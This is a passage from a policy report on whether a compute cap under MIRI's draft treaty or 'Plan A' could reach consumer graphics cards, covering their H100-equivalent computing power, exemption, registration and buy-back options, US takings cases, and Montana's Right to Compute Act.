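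The table compares this estimate with AI companies' hardware. The figures for AI developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the total for AI chips comes from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| RTX 5090s in desktop PCs (about 1.1 million) | 230,000 |
| RTX 4090s in desktop PCs (about 1.9 million) | 320,000 |
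| All desktop graphics cards (about 190 million) | 9.6 million |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Five leading AI developers together, December 2025 | 6.1 million |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million |

Desktop graphics cards had about half as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled that year and expects similar growth in 2026, so the ratio is probably now between a sixth and a quarter. It will keep falling unless AI companies stop buying chips.

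The two fastest gaming cards make up less than 2% of the stock and about 6% of its computing power. A government could feasibly register just those cards, but that would leave about 94% of the computing power uncounted.

### Exempting, registering or buying back old cards

The simplest choice is to exempt any card sold before the law. The United States did something like this with machine guns. In 1986 it barred civilians from buying newly made ones but let them keep and resell those already registered with the federal government, which now cost tens of thousands of dollars. Old graphics cards could also gain value if new ones were scarce or throttled. Someone who wanted a secret cluster would have a good reason to collect them, so the exemption would need a limit per owner.

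Registration would show officials where the cards were, but only if owners came forward. When Canada required owners to register rifles and shotguns, its government expected the programme to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees. The cost reached roughly C$1 billion within a decade, and Parliament abolished the register in 2012. Graphics cards would probably be harder to register. There are 190 million of them worldwide, compared with the millions of guns Canada had to record, and many people with a family PC don't know which card is inside, while most people know whether they own a gun.

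A buy-back gives owners a reason to cooperate. Australia bought about 650,000 guns after a mass shooting in 1996 and paid for them with a temporary levy on taxpayers. Buying the estimated 1.1 million RTX 5090s at November's lowest price would cost about $7.3 billion. Buying every desktop card would cost $38 billion, even at $200 a card. Many owners would spend the money on a replacement unless the government also restricted sales.

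The harshest option is to require owners to surrender their cards without payment. This would cost the government little, at least until owners sued, but it would encourage people to hide them.

### What MIRI's draft and Plan A would do

MIRI's draft exempts small holdings and requires owners to register clusters above its ceiling. Owners keep title to their chips even if they have to move them into a monitored data centre. Notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggest that governments could do this in stages. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days, those with more than 10,000 another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. Staging would give a studio time to sell a few cards, but it would also give a government more time to hide some of its own chips.

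Moving the cards might be temporary. The notes estimate that engineers need another two to five years to develop secure monitoring that works inside a chip. Fitting it to chips that officials already track might then take another year or two, after which the chips might not need to be kept in one place. But gathering chips also makes them easier to destroy if a country persistently breaks the treaty, which the notes consider an advantage, so a studio that obeyed the rules could lose its cards because of its government's violations.

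The notes' reason for not registering every chip is that few H100-equivalents are expected to remain outside the large clusters that officials catalogue. This is reasonable for data-centre chips, but if gaming cards count as AI chips, almost ten million H100-equivalents are outside those clusters, and most would stay unregistered.

Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would move existing AI chips to licensed data centres, so a hobbyist with a used H100 might no longer be able to keep it at home. Gaming cards would stay where they are.

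This leaves a gap in Plan A's accounts, though a less serious one than it first appears. One concern in Plan A is that a government might hide 1.5% of AI chips. By end-of-2025 figures, that is 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the world's desktop cards have about 30 times as much computing power. But to match the hidden chips, a government would have to collect six million average cards or 1.4 million RTX 5090s, which is more 5090s than there are in desktop PCs.

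### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. The rule also applies to the states. Two Supreme Court cases, one about raisins and one about feathers, suggest how the rule might apply to graphics cards.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a programme that supported the price of raisins by keeping some off the market. Growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, which in one season demanded 47%. The Hornes, a Californian family, refused, and the government fined them nearly $700,000. The Supreme Court ruled that the demand was a taking and that the Constitution protects goods as fully as land. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much, but treated such a limit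 differently because the government would not be taking anyone's raisins.

In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders wanted to sell Native American artefacts that contained eagle feathers. Federal rules banned the sale even if the bird had died before the law protected it. The traders lost their most profitable use of the artefacts, but the Court found no taking because they could still keep the objects, give them away, leave them to their children or charge people to look at them.

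If the government ordered people to hand over their graphics cards, the case would resemble *Horne*, and it would probably have to pay them. If it only banned resale, the case would be more like *Andrus*, and owners would probably get nothing, even if their cards lost most of their resale value. Plan A's requirement for permission to resell AI chips is closer to *Andrus*. A cap on new production would be even less likely to require compensation.

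Many possible rules fall between the two cases. For these, courts usually weigh how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when buying the property, and the kind of measure the government chose. In 2018 New Jersey banned gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds. A federal appeals court found no taking, partly because owners could sell their magazines to someone allowed to have them, or modify them to hold fewer rounds. A compute cap could offer similar choices. A studio with 50 RTX 5090s could meet MIRI's memory limit by selling ten, which would bring in about $66,000 at November's prices and cost taxpayers nothing. Owners might also be allowed to keep a card if they install a throttle.

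A rule forcing owners to move their cards to a data centre is harder to judge. The owners would keep title and could use the cards remotely, but the traders in *Andrus* kept physical possession of their objects. An esports arena would have a better claim than an animator who can work over the internet.

Governments have sometimes banned possession of an item without paying its owners. A US federal rule of December 2018 gave owners of bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Owners who sued for compensation lost. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024, but on the separate ground that officials had misread the law on machine guns. A government could argue that a large cluster is similarly dangerous, but the argument would be much weaker for a single graphics card, which is dangerous, if at all, only in combination with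 many others.

### State laws on a right to compute

Unlike the compensation rule, which determines whether a government must pay for a restriction, a right-to-compute law determines whether it may impose one at all. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law, according to *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

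The Act limits restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. If a restriction infringes people's rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware of every kind, software, networks and sensors. The rule applies to permits and administrative practices as well as to laws.

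Montana's test is a form of what American courts call strict scrutiny. The state's interest must be of the highest order, and the state must have no less restrictive way to serve it. For an ordinary economic regulation, a state normally has to show only that the rule is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and it nearly always succeeds.

The Act gives four examples of a compelling interest:

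- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list is not exhaustive. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the Montana Legislature, accepted only interests in public health or safety, but the final Act dropped those words. The Act's preamble acknowledges that industry leaders worry about powerful computing.

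If a Montana city banned people from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents at home, preventing a catastrophe would plainly count as an interest of the highest order, but the city would also have to prove that the limit was necessary. MIRI argues for a low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. That uncertainty is a reason for caution in a treaty negotiation, but it would weaken the city's defence because the burden of proof is on the government. A noise limit on a mining farm would be much easier to defend, because the Act specifically allows measures against nuisances from data centres.

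The words "for lawful purposes" are open to argument. Montana could make a large training run illegal and then claim that hardware for it has no lawful purpose. An owner could reply that the ban on training is itself a restriction on using a computer and has to pass the test first. The owner's reading seems better, since otherwise the state could avoid the Act by outlawing whatever it wanted to restrict.

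Montana's legislature can also repeal the Act or make exceptions to it, as it can with any other statute. The Act says that the state constitution already contains this right, which might help an owner in court, but judges decide what the constitution means.

Other states have considered similar laws. New Hampshire's bill reached the Senate in the spring of 2026 but ended in further study. It did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). The bill used much the same test as Montana's. It relied on the state's constitutional right to privacy as well as on property and expression (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes*, 2026).

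An Ohio House committee approved an amended Right to Compute Act on 10 June 2026, the latest step listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). According to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, the bill would limit further regulation of certain computing systems and, like Montana's Act, require risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls. If the legislature doesn't pass the bill before its two-year session ends in December, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

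### Why a state law would not stop a federal cap

Montana's Act binds only the state and its local governments. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and the Act says it does not displace federal laws. A gamer in Montana would still have to obey a federal compute cap.

Congress could probably regulate even cards that never leave the owner's home. Its power over trade between states is broad, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court let it ban cannabis that patients grew for their own medical use in a state that allowed this. A cap on computing power would be more clearly connected to interstate trade, because almost all graphics cards are bought rather than made at home.

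A treaty can also override state law, but not every treaty binds private people directly. MIRI's draft mostly sets obligations for governments, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to apply it to owners of graphics cards. Congress similarly passed a law to carry out a 1916 treaty with Britain that protected birds migrating between Canada and the United States. Missouri objected that birds were the state's business, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1920. The ban on selling feathers at issue in *Andrus v. Allard* came partly from the same law.

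If Congress wanted a hardware restriction to cover ordinary households, it would need to say so clearly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty against a woman who had spread an irritant on a door handle to hurt her husband's lover. The Supreme Court refused to read the law that broadly without a clear sign that Congress intended it. If a law defined "AI chip" vaguely, a gamer's lawyer could argue that it should be read narrowly too. A treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the government would still owe compensation for any cards it took.

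States could make a federal cap harder to administer. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not force local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Montana could similarly refuse to register graphics cards or handle surrendered ones, leaving federal officials to do the work. That would matter little if the cap covered only a few hundred data centres, but a great deal if it were low enough to include gaming PCs.

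### The arguments over a right to compute

Supporters of right-to-compute laws mainly want to shift the burden of proof from citizens to government. ALEC Action belongs to a network that writes model bills for conservative state legislators, including one on the right to compute. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, it argues that citizens should not have to persuade officials that a technology is lawful. It wants governments to act on evidence of a real threat and to punish illegal behaviour instead of regulating the technology. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, adds in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that people now need computers to speak, invent and use their property.

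Punishing the behaviour works well for fraud, because the police can find the fraudster and the victim can get some money back. It works badly for the catastrophe that worries MIRI, which would leave nobody alive to prosecute or be prosecuted. People who think such a catastrophe is unlikely will find the supporters' argument persuasive, but others will object that waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

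Opponents can also object that the laws are too broad. Montana's definition covers almost anything that stores or processes information, and the state's legal test applies to school district rules as well as state ones. A pupil might argue that a ban on phones in class needs a compelling justification, and the district would have to pay for a lawyer even though it would probably win.

The breadth also helps owners who need little protection. The James Madison Institute says Montana's right covers organisations as well as individuals, so a company with 100,000 AI chips can invoke it as easily as someone with one gaming card. A state that mainly wanted to protect people at home could write a narrower law that guarantees the right to keep and use, say, two H100-equivalents per household and leaves larger clusters to ordinary regulation.
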